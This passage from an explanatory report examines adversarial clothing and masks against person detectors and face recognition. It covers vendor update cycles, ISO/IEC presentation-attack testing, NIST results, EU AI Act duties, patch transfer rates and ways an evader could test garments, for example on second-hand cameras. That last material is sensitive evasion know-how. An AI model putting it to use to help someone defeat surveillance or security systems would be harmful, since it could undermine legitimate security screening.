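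The specification does not mention adversarial testing. It is meant to keep accuracy on ordinary traffic above the minimum as plates and vehicles change, and a supplier could do that for four years without ever testing its software on a patterned car. It covers only vehicles, and it sets out what a supplier must do, not which updates were installed. Still, it shows that at least one public customer expected new recognition software about every three months, much more often than an evader could assume from the age of the cameras.

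### What the dates on one camera show

SimeonOnSecurity's *50+ Critical Security Vulnerabilities Expose Nation’s Largest Private Surveillance Network* relays security researcher Micah Lee's analysis of dated files from the stolen Flock camera. The camera ran a version of Android 8.1 that Flock had built on 5 June 2025, but that version included security fixes only up to June 2018.

The camera's software was little more than a year old, though judging by the security fixes alone, it could have seemed unchanged for eight years. A vendor can produce new versions of its own programs on top of an operating system that it has stopped patching. It can also fix security holes every month and leave the detection model alone. Reports of unpatched cameras are therefore weak evidence about how often their models change.

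The build date also leaves the age of the detection models uncertain. If the models were new in the June 2025 version and Flock had not changed them since, they were about 15 months old when the files became public in September 2026. But Flock may have updated them separately or copied older ones into the new version. The camera could receive updates, as The Blaze counts around 20 apps on it and lists receiving updates among their tasks.

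An update sent to a camera may also fail to install. The same camera's logs recorded about 27,000 errors caused by a lack of storage space, along with crashes and reboots. The storage errors occurred when the camera tried to save full-resolution images, so they do not show that any update failed. Still, Flock says it has more than 120,000 cameras in the field, and it should expect some of them to miss any given release. If 2% did, more than 2,400 cameras would still be running the old model.

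### Two worked cases

The two invented cases below use numbers to show the gap between a fast and a slow update route. In both, a design becomes public on day 0, the garment works on the models then in use, and the vendor does the same work. Case A is a cloud service. Case B is a model built into a camera that the operator will keep for another five years without replacing the model.

| Step | Case A: cloud service | Case B: model on the camera |
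|---|---|---|
| Vendor notices the design | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| Vendor has labelled images | Day 17 | Day 17 |
| Retraining ends | Day 20 | Day 20 |
| Checks on ordinary video end | Day 27 | Day 27 |
| Vendor releases the model | Day 34 | Day 34, for new cameras only |
| Hardened model analyses the video | Day 35 | Never on this camera |
| Days of useful wear | 35 | 1,825 |

Few people will own the garment on day 0, so most get less use out of it than the table suggests. For someone who receives it later,

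days of useful wear = days until a resistant model analyses the video − days until the garment arrives

If the garment takes three weeks to make and deliver, its owner has 14 useful days in case A and 1,804 in case B. If it takes six weeks, the garment is already out of date in case A when it arrives.

A contract for quarterly updates falls between the two cases. The supplier has a hardened model ready on day 27, but if it has just sent out an update, the customer could wait another 91 days for the next one. If the customer installed each update at once, the garment would stop working between day 27 and day 118.

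In case A the vendor reacts to every new design, and in case B the camera never gets a new model. Real systems could lie anywhere in between. The Czech specification and the stolen camera suggest that case B is less typical than the age of the hardware might imply, but the specification concerns vehicles and the camera is a single device.

A wearer who walks through a city may pass both kinds of camera. The wearer can't tell from the housing where the model runs, who updates it or when it was last updated, and can't see whether the camera has logged anyone. The wearer also learns little from two months without trouble, because they may have escaped detection every time, or the cameras may have logged them on every walk from day 35 without anyone acting on it.

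Updating a single camera can greatly reduce a wearer's chance of evading every camera on a route. Suppose that the garment has a 75% chance of evading each unhardened camera and a 5% chance of evading a hardened one, and that the results are independent. On a route with five unhardened cameras, the chance of evading all of them is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. If the vendor hardens one of the five, the chance falls to 0.75⁴ × 0.05, or less than 2%. A wearer who wants to stay out of every log therefore has to plan for the vendor that updates fastest, while one who only wants to appear in fewer logs can benefit for years from vendors that update slowly.

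### Replacements that have nothing to do with the pattern

Vendors replace models for many reasons unrelated to adversarial clothing, such as to improve accuracy, use a faster chip or detect new kinds of object. Any of these replacements can break a pattern by accident, because the pattern was optimised for the old model's weights and works on the new model only if it transfers. CV Dazzle's early looks failed this way when the industry moved to neural networks.

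Frequent updates make it more likely that one will break a pattern by accident. If each routine update independently had a 20% chance of breaking a given pattern, the chance that at least one of four updates would break it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Over the 18 updates in the Czech specification, it would be 98%. The 20% is an invented figure, and the true one would depend on how different each new model was. If a vendor only adds some training images to the same network, the pattern's effect may be almost unchanged.

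An update can also make an old pattern work again. The hardening exists only in the trained weights, so a vendor loses it by moving to a new network trained on ordinary images. This could easily happen when a vendor switches from Faster R-CNN to YOLO for speed, since PBCAT does not yet cover YOLO detectors.

The same result can come about in less obvious ways. A new model may give everyone slightly lower scores, so that a wearer whom the old model would have logged at 0.30 now falls below the unchanged threshold. The vendor may also withdraw a hardened model because it crashes or raises too many false alarms, and restore the previous one. A newer model can also be more vulnerable than the one it replaces, as the tests on image classifiers showed.

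If an update can both break and revive a pattern, what matters is how often each happens. Let b be the chance that an update breaks a pattern that works, and r the chance that it revives one that doesn't. In the long run, the two kinds of change balance, so

share of versions on which the pattern works = r / (b + r)

With b at 20% and r at 10%, the pattern would work on a third of all later versions, but its owner could not tell which ones. This applies only to updates made without regard to the pattern. A vendor could bring r close to zero by keeping test images of every known design and refusing to release a model that did worse on them than the last one. Software companies routinely use such tests to stop old faults from returning. The Czech specification does not require such a test for adversarial patterns, so an update that brought back an old weakness could still meet all the specification's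 accuracy targets.

### Whether any vendor trains on publicised patterns

Cluley (2026) reports in *An "invisible" car?* that Swearingen is keeping his strongest patterns offline so that camera manufacturers cannot train against them. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, treats this as the logical precaution in an arms race. His secrecy suggests that he expects manufacturers to respond, but he has no more access to Flock's training plans than anyone else outside the company.

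Flock has said little about how often its deployed camera models change. The reports by Cluley, TechSpot and Carscoops on the August 2026 demonstration quote no reply from the company. The product changes Flock announced that week dealt with retention, data sharing and the misuse of searches. When the contents of the stolen camera became public a month later, Flock called the camera's removal illegal and invited the hackers to report any security flaws.

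No vendor named in this coverage has publicly confirmed training a deployed model on a publicised pattern, so it is unverified whether any has done so. Their silence does not show that none has, because a vendor that has hardened its model gains little from a disclosure that would prompt designers to make a new pattern, and a vendor that has not would probably not want to say so.

Updating a camera after a clothing design is known helps the operator only if the vendor can retrain the detector to handle that design. Vendors probably can, but nobody outside these companies has seen them do it. Cloud services could deploy a retrained model within weeks. If the camera runs its own detector, the vendor would also have to get the new model onto the device.

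## Whether biometric standards require protection against adversarial clothing

A vendor with no commercial reason to harden its model might do so if a standard or law required it. The closest international standards are the ISO/IEC 30107 series, which covers the use of masks, photos and other objects to fool biometric systems. The series describes how to test a product's defences against such attacks, but it doesn't require vendors to build any, and it barely applies to adversarial clothing such as a patterned hoodie.

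### Impostors and concealers

Biometric systems automatically recognise people by their bodies or behaviour, such as a face, a fingerprint or a way of walking. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the system's capture equipment "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". An impostor tries to be recognised as someone else, for example by unlocking a phone with a mask of its owner's face. A concealer tries to avoid being recognised as anyone in the system's records, for example by entering a casino in disguise after being banned from gambling there, or by wearing a patterned mask to defeat face recognition.

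The ISO/IEC term "presentation attack instrument" includes any object used in an attack, so a mask printed with abstract shapes can qualify even though it does not imitate a body part. The narrower term "artefact" refers to a copy of a biometric characteristic or a synthetic version of one, such as a rubber fingerprint.

Presentation attack detection (PAD) is software or hardware that automatically separates attacks from ordinary use. Whether something counts as an attack depends on the person's goal, which PAD cannot determine. If two people wear the same mask, one to hide and the other to avoid catching flu, PAD cannot distinguish the attack from ordinary use.

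### Testing one kind of attack at a time

Testers follow ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), which groups attacks into species. A species consists of objects made by the same method, such as silicone masks from one production process. Testers calculate the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) separately for each species, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) for people using the system normally:

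APCER = attacks of one species accepted as genuine / all attacks of that species

BPCER = genuine presentations flagged as attacks / all genuine presentations

In an invented test, 1,000 travellers look into a camera normally and testers make 400 attacks.

| What the camera films | Presentations | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers without a disguise | 1,000 | 20 flagged as attacks | BPCER 2% |
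| Printed photos | 200 | 2 accepted as genuine | APCER 1% |
| Silicone masks | 100 | 5 accepted as genuine | APCER 5% |
| Patterned masks | 100 | 40 accepted as genuine | APCER 40% |

The software accepted 47 of the 400 attacks, or about 12%. That average understates the risk, because an attacker who knew the results would wear the patterned mask and succeed 40% of the time. If the three attacks require similar skill and resources, the summary figure under Part 3 is the highest of the three rates, 40%.

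The vendor could set the software to flag suspected attacks more readily. It might then accept only 10 of the patterned masks but flag 150 ordinary travellers, which would lower that APCER to 10% and raise the BPCER to 15%. Readers can therefore learn little about a product from a test report that gives only one of the two rates.

ISO/IEC illustrates the problem with averages by comparing two systems tested on ten species. One detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an average of 90%. The other detects 85% of the attacks from each species. The first system is less secure despite its higher average, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species can get through every time. A camera that handles every published pattern except one has the same weakness.

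If the testers in the invented example had left out patterned masks, the vendor could have truthfully reported a highest APCER of 5%. ISO/IEC warns that error rates for one set of attacks do not apply to another, and that a more skilled tester may get higher rates with the same type of attack instrument. Even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. A vendor that updates its model every three months would therefore need to repeat the test after each update.

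Part 3 covers how to measure and report performance. It deliberately does not standardise any particular defence, and it has no grades. The levels many vendors advertise belong to the testing programme of a laboratory called iBeta, according to *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a page from VU Security, a company that sells identity checks. A vendor can follow Part 3 correctly and report a very poor result, though a customer can write a maximum error rate into a contract.

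### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used these error rates in a large public evaluation, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). It tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 ordinary presentations. NIST tested all 82 on detecting impersonation and 27 of them also on detecting evasion, its term for concealment.

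Ngan and colleagues planned to keep every attack type secret, to stop developers from tuning their software to the test. They later named three that several developers' software could detect well: photos shown on paper or a screen, flexible silicone masks, and protective face masks. For each type, the table gives the best algorithm's APCER when that algorithm flagged no more than 1% of ordinary images as attacks.

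| Attack type | Best at detecting impersonation | Best at detecting evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, with the edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | not tested | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | not tested | 0% |
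| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | not tested | 5.2% |

Evasion was harder to detect than impersonation in every type of attack tested for both. More algorithms were tested on impersonation (82) than on evasion (27), which gives the best impersonation result an advantage, but this doesn't fully explain the gap because individual products showed it too. One algorithm from the Taiwanese company Cyberlink missed 1% of silicone masks when tested on impersonation and 60% when tested on evasion. Adversarial clothing is worn to evade recognition, so operators worried about it face the harder detection problem.

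Results also varied widely between products, and an algorithm that did well against one kind of mask did not necessarily do well against another. Two algorithms from the US company Rank One missed none of the protective masks, while the tenth-best algorithm missed 51%. Neither Rank One algorithm was among the ten best at detecting evasion with silicone masks, where the tenth-best missed 68%.

To catch 99% of attacks of undisclosed type 4, the best algorithm for detecting evasion also had to flag 19% of ordinary images. Combining the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on most evasion attacks, and some algorithms did better with video than with stills.

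Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concluded that businesses using the best software could be confident of catching most spoof attempts. Mei Ngan was more cautious in NIST's announcement, saying that some developers' algorithms caught two or three types of attack but "none caught them all". Her assessment is the better guide for evasion because of the results for type 4.

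The protective masks included some made of patterned fabric, but these do not appear to have been adversarial designs. Ngan and colleagues describe the masks only as commonly used ones without printed facial features. Software could pass this part of the test by detecting that something covered the mouth. The subjects were also cooperative, kept a neutral expression and stood near the centre of the picture, so the results are a poor guide to how the software would perform on people walking past a street camera.

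### What has changed since 2023

The 2023 edition of Part 3, which replaced the 2017 edition, is still the published version on ISO/IEC's page. The current edition of Part 4, on testing mobile devices, dates from 2024. A working group is revising ISO/IEC 19989-3, a related standard on the security evaluation of PAD.

Much of the newer work concerns digital attacks. NIST (2025) dealt with morphed photos, which blend faces so that two people can use one passport. A project registered in May 2026, ISO/IEC 26655, is meant to standardise tests of deepfake detection. According to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, another project will cover injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds false data into the system instead of showing something to the sensor. None of these projects covers printed clothes.

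### A patterned mask at a border gate

Patterned masks can defeat face recognition. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Tel Aviv University had people walk down a corridor past a camera in various masks. According to Biometric Update's *New adversarial mask designs evade facial recognition systems*, the software recognised only 3.34% of participants in the adversarial mask, compared with at least 83.34% in the other masks. It still detected a face each time but could not match it to the right person.

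The ISO/IEC 30107 series clearly covers someone who wears such a mask at an automatic border gate to avoid recognition. The gate is a biometric system, the traveller presents a face to its camera, and the mask is meant to interfere with the result.

The mask would be of little use at a gate that only compares the traveller with their passport photo, because the gate stays closed when the faces don't match. Concealment helps only if the gate also searches a watchlist and lets through anyone it doesn't find there. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC standard has a separate measure for this, the share of concealment attacks in which the system fails to return the concealer's identity.

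### The same mask under a street camera

The same measure seems to apply when police run live face recognition on a street camera to search for people on a watchlist. This is because ISO/IEC mentions block-lists and says a concealer may want the system to return no names so that no human operator takes a closer look.

Deciding what counts as normal use is difficult. Part 3 defines it as interacting with the capture equipment in the way the system's policy intends. A traveller at a gate is told to stand still and look at the camera, but someone walking down a street gets no instructions and may not know the camera is there. If a scarf, a bowed head or a medical mask is normal on that street, a tester has to decide whether flagging it is a correct detection or a false alarm. Two laboratories could reasonably decide differently and so report different error rates for the same software.

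The false-alarm rate that suits a gate, where an officer can ask the traveller to remove the mask and try again, is also too high for a street. At 1%, the limit in NIST's table, the software would flag 1,000 of every 100,000 passers-by in ordinary dress.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems — Part 1*, is more relevant to street surveillance. It applies to live watchlists and to searches of recorded video, and gives guidance on choosing and placing cameras. An operator could follow it when setting up the system, but would still need to decide how to test masks.

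### A patterned hoodie and a person detector

A hoodie that hides its wearer from a person detector usually falls outside the ISO/IEC 30107 series. A biometric system exists to recognise individuals, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2021), the final draft of the vocabulary on which the series relies. A person detector that counts shoppers or raises an alarm when someone enters an empty warehouse does not recognise individuals. BSI's *Information technology. Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems* describes tasks such as estimating crowd density only as "related" to biometrics.

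The case is less clear if the camera's software searches for faces only inside the boxes that the person detector draws. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the capture part of a biometric system includes any sub-process needed to capture a sample. The detector is arguably such a sub-process, and the hoodie interferes with it. Part 3 has a measure that would suit this attack, the share of attacks that cause no response from the equipment.

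That measure can mislead when applied to street cameras. Ngan and colleagues counted an image as a detected attack when an algorithm failed to process it, because a failure is suspicious. This makes sense at a gate, which stays closed if the camera finds no face, but a person evading a street camera wants the software not to respond. If software failed to process 90 of 100 images of people in a patterned hoodie, NIST's rule would count 90 detected attacks, although the operator would have missed 90 people.

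### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes much closer to requiring protection. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the vendors, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, they must take measures against adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A garment optimised to fool a detector fits that description well.

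The words "where appropriate" give vendors some discretion. A vendor could argue that hardening isn't appropriate if it would make the system miss many more people in ordinary clothes than it would catch in adversarial ones. That argument would be weaker for a system meant to find people who are trying to hide.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of these covers different cases from the ISO/IEC definitions. The list includes remote biometric identification, which is identifying people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. The Act bans most police use of live face recognition in public places, but where it permits the technology on a street, the system is high-risk. The mask that was an arguable case under ISO/IEC 30107 is therefore clearly relevant under Article 15.

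The Act exempts systems that only verify a claimed identity, so a border gate that just checks whether a traveller matches their passport is probably not high-risk. The clearest case under the ISO/IEC standards may therefore fall outside Article 15. A gate that also searches a watchlist is harder to exempt.

An ordinary person detector in a shop or on a street is not on the list, because it identifies nobody. But the list does include systems that public authorities use in border control for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons". Article 15 could therefore require protection against a hoodie worn past a camera on a border fence, but not against the same hoodie worn in a shopping centre. If a person detector feeds a face recognition system, it is part of a high-risk system, and the vendor could not easily ignore its weaknesses.

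These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as remote biometric identification and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have a separate, later deadline. Vendors and regulators could disagree about whether retraining a model is a significant change.

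The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard, a vendor that follows it is legally presumed to have met the duty. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited the late arrival of these standards as a main reason, and none was yet available for Article 15. Without one, vendors have to choose their own tests.

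Article 15 sets no maximum error rate and does not specify whether testers must design their patterns against the finished model. The choice of patterns could determine whether a system appears to comply. In filmed tests by Zhang and colleagues, an adversarially trained detector resisted an older outfit but usually missed the wearer of one made to defeat it. A vendor that tested only the older outfit could present the same detector as robust.

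## What vendors and evaders can each see and test

A vendor can test its finished model against patterns designed to defeat it, but an evader can rarely even find out which model a camera uses. The table compares what each side usually knows.

| Information | Vendor | Evader |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Has them | Has only those of public models |
| Training data | Chose it | Can guess that it includes common public photo collections |
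| Confidence threshold | Sets the default, which the operator may change | Cannot find it out |
| Camera settings | Knows the hardware and how the software resizes each image | Can see the housing and roughly where the camera points |
| The other side's designs | Can buy or download any published pattern, but not a private one | Cannot tell whether or how the vendor hardened the model |
| Result of an attempt | Has the detections, but no record of people the software missed | Usually learns nothing |

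The vendor's advantage is greatest with published designs. A vendor can put a shirt on an employee and film it all week. For patches, it can skip much of this work by downloading the 94,000 test images that Zheng and colleagues released. Two earlier public collections had only 1,011 and 9,266 images. Training existing defences on the new collection raised average precision (AP) by a mean of about 15 percentage points.

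The vendor can also recreate a successful attempt with a copy of the garment, but the evader can't recreate the camera.

Even a good test result can be hard to interpret without knowing the operator's confidence threshold. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) filmed printed adversarial clothes with a Hikvision surveillance camera and ran the video through YOLOv5. The clothes lowered the detector's average confidence from 84.30% to 39.38%. At a threshold of 50%, the software would miss the wearer in a typical frame, but at 25% it would log them.

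A pattern's effect also depends on how many pixels the wearer fills. The Hikvision camera's picture was 1,920 pixels wide, with an 87.6-degree field of view. At 30 metres, the longest distance in the test, someone 1.7 metres tall would be about 57 pixels high. If the software shrank the picture to 416 pixels wide, the person would be about 12 pixels high. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) explains that resizing mixes neighbouring colours, which weakens fine patterns. An evader can estimate the distance to a camera but not how much its software shrinks the picture.

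### Why a pattern can work on an unfamiliar model

Detectors often learn the same task from the same photos. All eight detectors that Huang and colleagues tested were trained on COCO, a large public collection of photos. Such models tend to rely on similar features to recognise a person, so a pattern that disrupts those features in one model may also disrupt them in another.

A simplified calculation shows how the effect can weaken. Let g_A be a list of numbers showing how strongly each pixel of the pattern affects model A's score, and let g_B be the same list for model B. A designer working with model A changes the pixels in the direction that lowers A's score fastest. For small changes,

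effect on B of a pattern made for A / effect on B of an equally strong pattern made for B = cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two lists. If both models respond to the pixels in the same way, φ is 0 degrees and the pattern keeps its full effect. If their responses are unrelated, φ is 90 degrees and the effect disappears.

Suppose a pattern made for B lowers its score from 0.89 to 0.19, a fall of 0.70. If cos φ is 0.5, a pattern made for A lowers B's score by 0.35, to 0.54. At a threshold of 0.25, only the first pattern hides the wearer, so a pattern can keep half its effect on the score and still fail. Printed patterns change pixels by large amounts, so the formula is only a rough guide.

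Models with different architectures combine pixels differently, which tends to increase the angle. *IAP* (2025), a paper on patches that fool image classifiers, found that transfer depended on the two models' relative sizes and how similar their architectures were.

### Transfer rates in digital tests

Bagley and colleagues made patches for YOLOv2 and pasted them onto photos to test other detectors. The table gives average precision (AP), which was 100% without a patch.

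| Detector tested | Random noise | 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues | One of Bagley and colleagues' patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.23% | 24.97% | 22.23% |
| YOLOv5, smallest version | 91.89% | 34.55% | 27.47% |
| YOLOv5, medium version | 96.69% | 74.14% | 62.36% |
| YOLOv5, largest version | 88.40% | 80.65% | 78.26% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54% | 72.55% | 68.86% |
| DETR | 77.68% | 51.22% | 48.89% |

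Both patches transferred well to the smallest YOLOv5 but badly to the largest, where the 2019 patch lowered AP by only about eight percentage points more than random noise did. An evader who correctly guessed that a camera ran YOLOv5 would still not know whether the patch would work.

Huang and colleagues tested clothing patterns on computer-rendered people set against pictures from roadside cameras. One of their detectors, D-DETR, uses a transformer, a type of network that relates different parts of an image.

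| Pattern made for | Detector tested | Attack success rate (ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81–29.90% |
| YOLO models | D-DETR | 16.19–61.90% |
| D-DETR | YOLO models | 74.10–74.67% |

In another of their tests, Faster R-CNN missed 5.52% of people in a plain white pattern, so a rate of 3.81% probably means the adversarial pattern had no effect. Patterns made for D-DETR worked better on YOLO than patterns made for YOLO worked on D-DETR. The angle in the formula is the same in both directions, so some detectors must also be easier to fool than others. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models produce their boxes and what their training rewards.

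It is uncertain how much effect a pattern loses on a different architecture. Huang and colleagues also report a pattern made for YOLOv2 that succeeded 79.24% of the time on Faster R-CNN, far above the range in the table, possibly because the test conditions differed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in both directions. Among YOLO models alone, *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) found that patterns reduced AP by an average of about 37% compared with non-adversarial reference patterns.

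Old published designs did poorly on newer detectors. Huang and colleagues tested the 2019 patch and the repeating texture by Hu, Huang and colleagues on small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12. The detectors still found 92% to 97% of the people. Huang and colleagues' own pattern, also made for YOLOv2, lowered the share to 64% on YOLOv8 and 67% on YOLOv10, but only to 92% on YOLOv12, which dates from 2025. Someone who bought a shirt with an older pattern would have little reason to expect it to work on a new camera, even one running a YOLO model.

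### Transfer outside the computer

Physical tests of transfer are much rarer. Bagley and colleagues tried their patches in a laboratory on detectors the patches were not designed for, but wrote that the results were "not good enough to be reported". If other teams also leave out their failures, the published rates make physical transfer look more reliable than it is.

The same team tested the patches more fully on YOLOv2, the model they were made for. They showed each patch on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, at distances of two to nine metres. The effect usually weakened with distance, but erratically, with occasional jumps. An evader who tested a pattern at three metres could not safely predict how well it would work at six.

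Huang and colleagues report a 74.8% success rate against YOLOv5 in their physical tests. They mounted a Hikvision camera three metres high indoors and five metres high outdoors, so it looked down on people much as a street camera does. They ran the video through research models rather than Hikvision's own software. Their result suggests that a pattern can still work when filmed through a real surveillance camera's lens and from its usual angle, but not that it would defeat Hikvision's own detector.

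An evader also can't see what the software does after detection. Many systems use a tracker to follow each person from frame to frame. In simulated video, Huang and colleagues' pattern raised the failure rate of ByteTrack, a tracker that relies on the detector's boxes, from 8.46% to 89.46%. The failure rate of SiamRPN++, which follows a person by comparing each frame with an earlier picture of them, rose only from 4.62% to 6.15%.

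### What substitute models and repeated queries reveal

A designer without access to the camera's model can design against several substitute models at once, as LowKey did, and hope the pattern also works on the camera's. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to make the outfit that defeated nine defences, but they had white-box access to three of the detectors. An evader who chooses the wrong substitutes may get no warning before wearing the garment.

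Trial and error of the kind Weckert described gives better information if the designer can query the actual system. The black-box version of *IAP*, which attacks image classifiers, starts with a substitute and then needs at most 12,000 queries. At one query a second, a program could send them to an online service in under three and a half hours. Someone walking past a camera ten times a day would need more than three years, and would usually not learn the results.

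An alert is also less informative than a score. At a threshold of 0.25, a pattern that lowers the score from 0.89 to 0.30 triggers the same alert as an ordinary shirt, so the designer can't tell that it nearly worked. Even with reliable alerts, checking a finished garment takes many attempts. Walking past the camera ten times without an alert would rule out only evasion rates below about 74% at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

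### Designed disguises against live face recognition

Petrelli and colleagues studied what people can achieve without designing for a particular model. They tested face recognition, not person detection, but had the same problem of choosing which software to test against.

Six product designers came up with 120 ways to avoid recognition, without discussing what the software could do. In spring 2021, the researchers tested 50 of these ideas on themselves with DeepFace, an open-source face recognition program, and found 19 that defeated every set-up they tried. They developed these into seven disguises: three patterned snoods (fabric tubes pulled up over the face), safety goggles, glasses that projected light, and two hats that lit up the face.

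Fourteen white participants then wore the disguises in a corridor, a hall and at a camera placed like one at passport control. The software did worse in the corridor and the hall, perhaps because of uneven lighting and high camera angles. The researchers used the passport-style camera for a larger test in July 2023 because recognition was hardest to avoid there.

The larger test had 39 participants: 22 white participants, 9 brown participants from India and 8 black participants from Nigeria. Petrelli and colleagues processed the videos with 54 combinations of face detectors, recognition models and ways of comparing faces. In January 2024, they ran the same videos through newer models. The table gives the share of participants that the best combination for each disguise correctly identified, first in 2023 and then in 2024.

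| Disguise | White participants | Indian participants | Nigerian participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, then 100% | 89%, then 100% | 88%, then 100% |
| Snood with crosses | 48%, then 95% | 56%, then 100% | 50%, then 100% |
| Snood with blobs | 33%, then 90% | 33%, then 89% | 25%, then 50% |
| Snood with lines | 18%, then 76% | 33%, then 100% | 25%, then 62% |
| Safety goggles | 40%, then 68% | 44%, then 89% | 43%, then 38% |
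| Hat shining white light on the face | 55%, then 45% | 78%, then 100% | 75%, then 88% |

An activist who tested a snood on the 2023 software could have been badly misled about the 2024 software. The newer models were much better at recognising people in most disguises, although they were general improvements and not responses to these disguises. Some figures are unreliable because the groups are small, with one Nigerian participant accounting for more than 12 percentage points. The results also favour the operator because they use the best combination for each disguise, while a real system would probably use one combination for everyone.

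The size of the database also affected recognition. The software initially had to choose from only the 39 participants. When the researchers added 3,000 other faces, one of the best new models recognised 20% of white participants in the snood with lines, down from 62%, and 24% of those in goggles, down from 50%. Recognition without a disguise fell only from 100% to 95%. The evader doesn't know how many faces are in the operator's database, which is another reason a home test can mislead.

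Petrelli and colleagues compared their results with earlier attacks that researchers had computed to exploit a model's weaknesses, often by altering photos digitally. Make-up, a face projected onto the wearer's own and a mask with a printed nose and mouth had all worked in those studies. In the team's early tests, two of three make-up designs failed, and so did the projected face and the mask. Petrelli's team infers that the earlier attacks worked because of the computed pattern, not the object that carried it. But a geometric make-up design and projected pink dots succeeded without computation, so an evader doesn't always need technical expertise.

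They also argue that digital attacks on photos are effective but leave out much of what affects live recognition, such as movement, lighting and camera angle. The criticism is fair, but they did not test computed attacks on the same participants, so the study can't show which approach works better in a corridor or at a gate.

Even a university team could not easily test a complete surveillance product. The team had planned to use CCTV cameras, but the system it obtained was closed and supplied only compressed video, so it used a high-quality USB camera instead. It also avoided commercial recognition services to protect the participants' privacy.

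### Tests on too few people

*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven studies of adversarial patches, T-shirts, caps and glasses, with particular attention to those that had wide press coverage. Two studies each tested their attack on one person, and the largest used ten. The number of people was unknown for the 2019 patch. Four of the seven gave no details about their participants, and only one reported race. None described consent procedures or formal ethics approval.

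The testers were often the researchers or their friends and colleagues. Clothing studies rarely varied the wearers' height and weight or how they wore the garment. Albert and colleagues did not dispute the digital results but objected to broad real-world claims based on so few people. Advocates had already approached several members of Albert's group about using such attacks in high-risk situations.

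In Petrelli and colleagues' 2023 study, the hat's white light reduced recognition much more for white participants than for Nigerian ones, probably because it washed out features on pale faces and made them clearer on dark faces. A team that tested the hat only on white colleagues would have overestimated its protection for everyone else.

Ethics approval has since become more common in clothing research, but the test groups are still small and their members similar. Hu and colleagues recruited three people aged 21 to 26 to wear their repeating texture. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* used three actors aged 25 to 27, all between 175 and 178 centimetres tall, though 93 people rated how natural the clothes looked. A short or heavily built buyer can learn little from these tests about how well a garment would work on them.

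Bagley and colleagues' cardboard cut-outs are a partial solution, because researchers can compare many patches in exactly the same position. But researchers can't use cardboard and a flat screen to test how a patch performs when its wearer walks or the shirt folds.

### What outsiders can buy and test

An evader is at less of a disadvantage if the vendor built its product on an open detector such as YOLO, because anyone can download a model similar to the camera's. This is probably common, since open detectors save vendors much of the work of building one, but vendors rarely disclose it. But a vendor may retrain the detector on its own video, which changes the weights. Even switching to a different size of the same detector can remove most of a patch's effect, as the YOLOv5 results show.

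Buying a used camera can help more. If the detector runs on the device, the buyer gets the model, the image processing and a default threshold together, and may get alerts that show whether a garment worked. The Mozilla Foundation's reporter got this kind of feedback from a home camera. A skilled researcher may be able to extract the model and gain white-box access. The noRecognition project has worked with a detector taken from a real camera.

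However, the purchased camera may run an older model than the same product on the street. Let q be the probability that both run the same version. Then

chance of evading the street camera = q × evasion rate on the purchased version + (1 − q) × evasion rate on the other version

Suppose a garment evades the purchased camera 90% of the time and a newer version 30% of the time. If q, the chance of facing the purchased version, is 40%, the overall chance of evasion is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30%, or 54%. The buyer can measure the 90%, but not the 30% or q.

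The operator may also have changed the threshold. A second-hand camera may no longer connect to the vendor's servers, where another model may do part of the processing. If the camera does connect, it may send the vendor pictures of the new pattern.

Independent researchers can test a camera with more garments and more varied people than a single buyer could, then publish the results. They have to obtain the product, and their findings apply only to the version they tested. The vendor can use their report to reproduce the failure and retrain the model. Evaders would then have to wait for someone to retest the updated camera.

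## How evaders can adapt: changing designs, private designs and changeable garments

Someone with a single patterned shirt depends on the vendor never training its detector on that pattern. An evader with more money or skill can switch between several designs, wear one that nobody has published, or wear a garment that changes its appearance.

### Choosing a design at random

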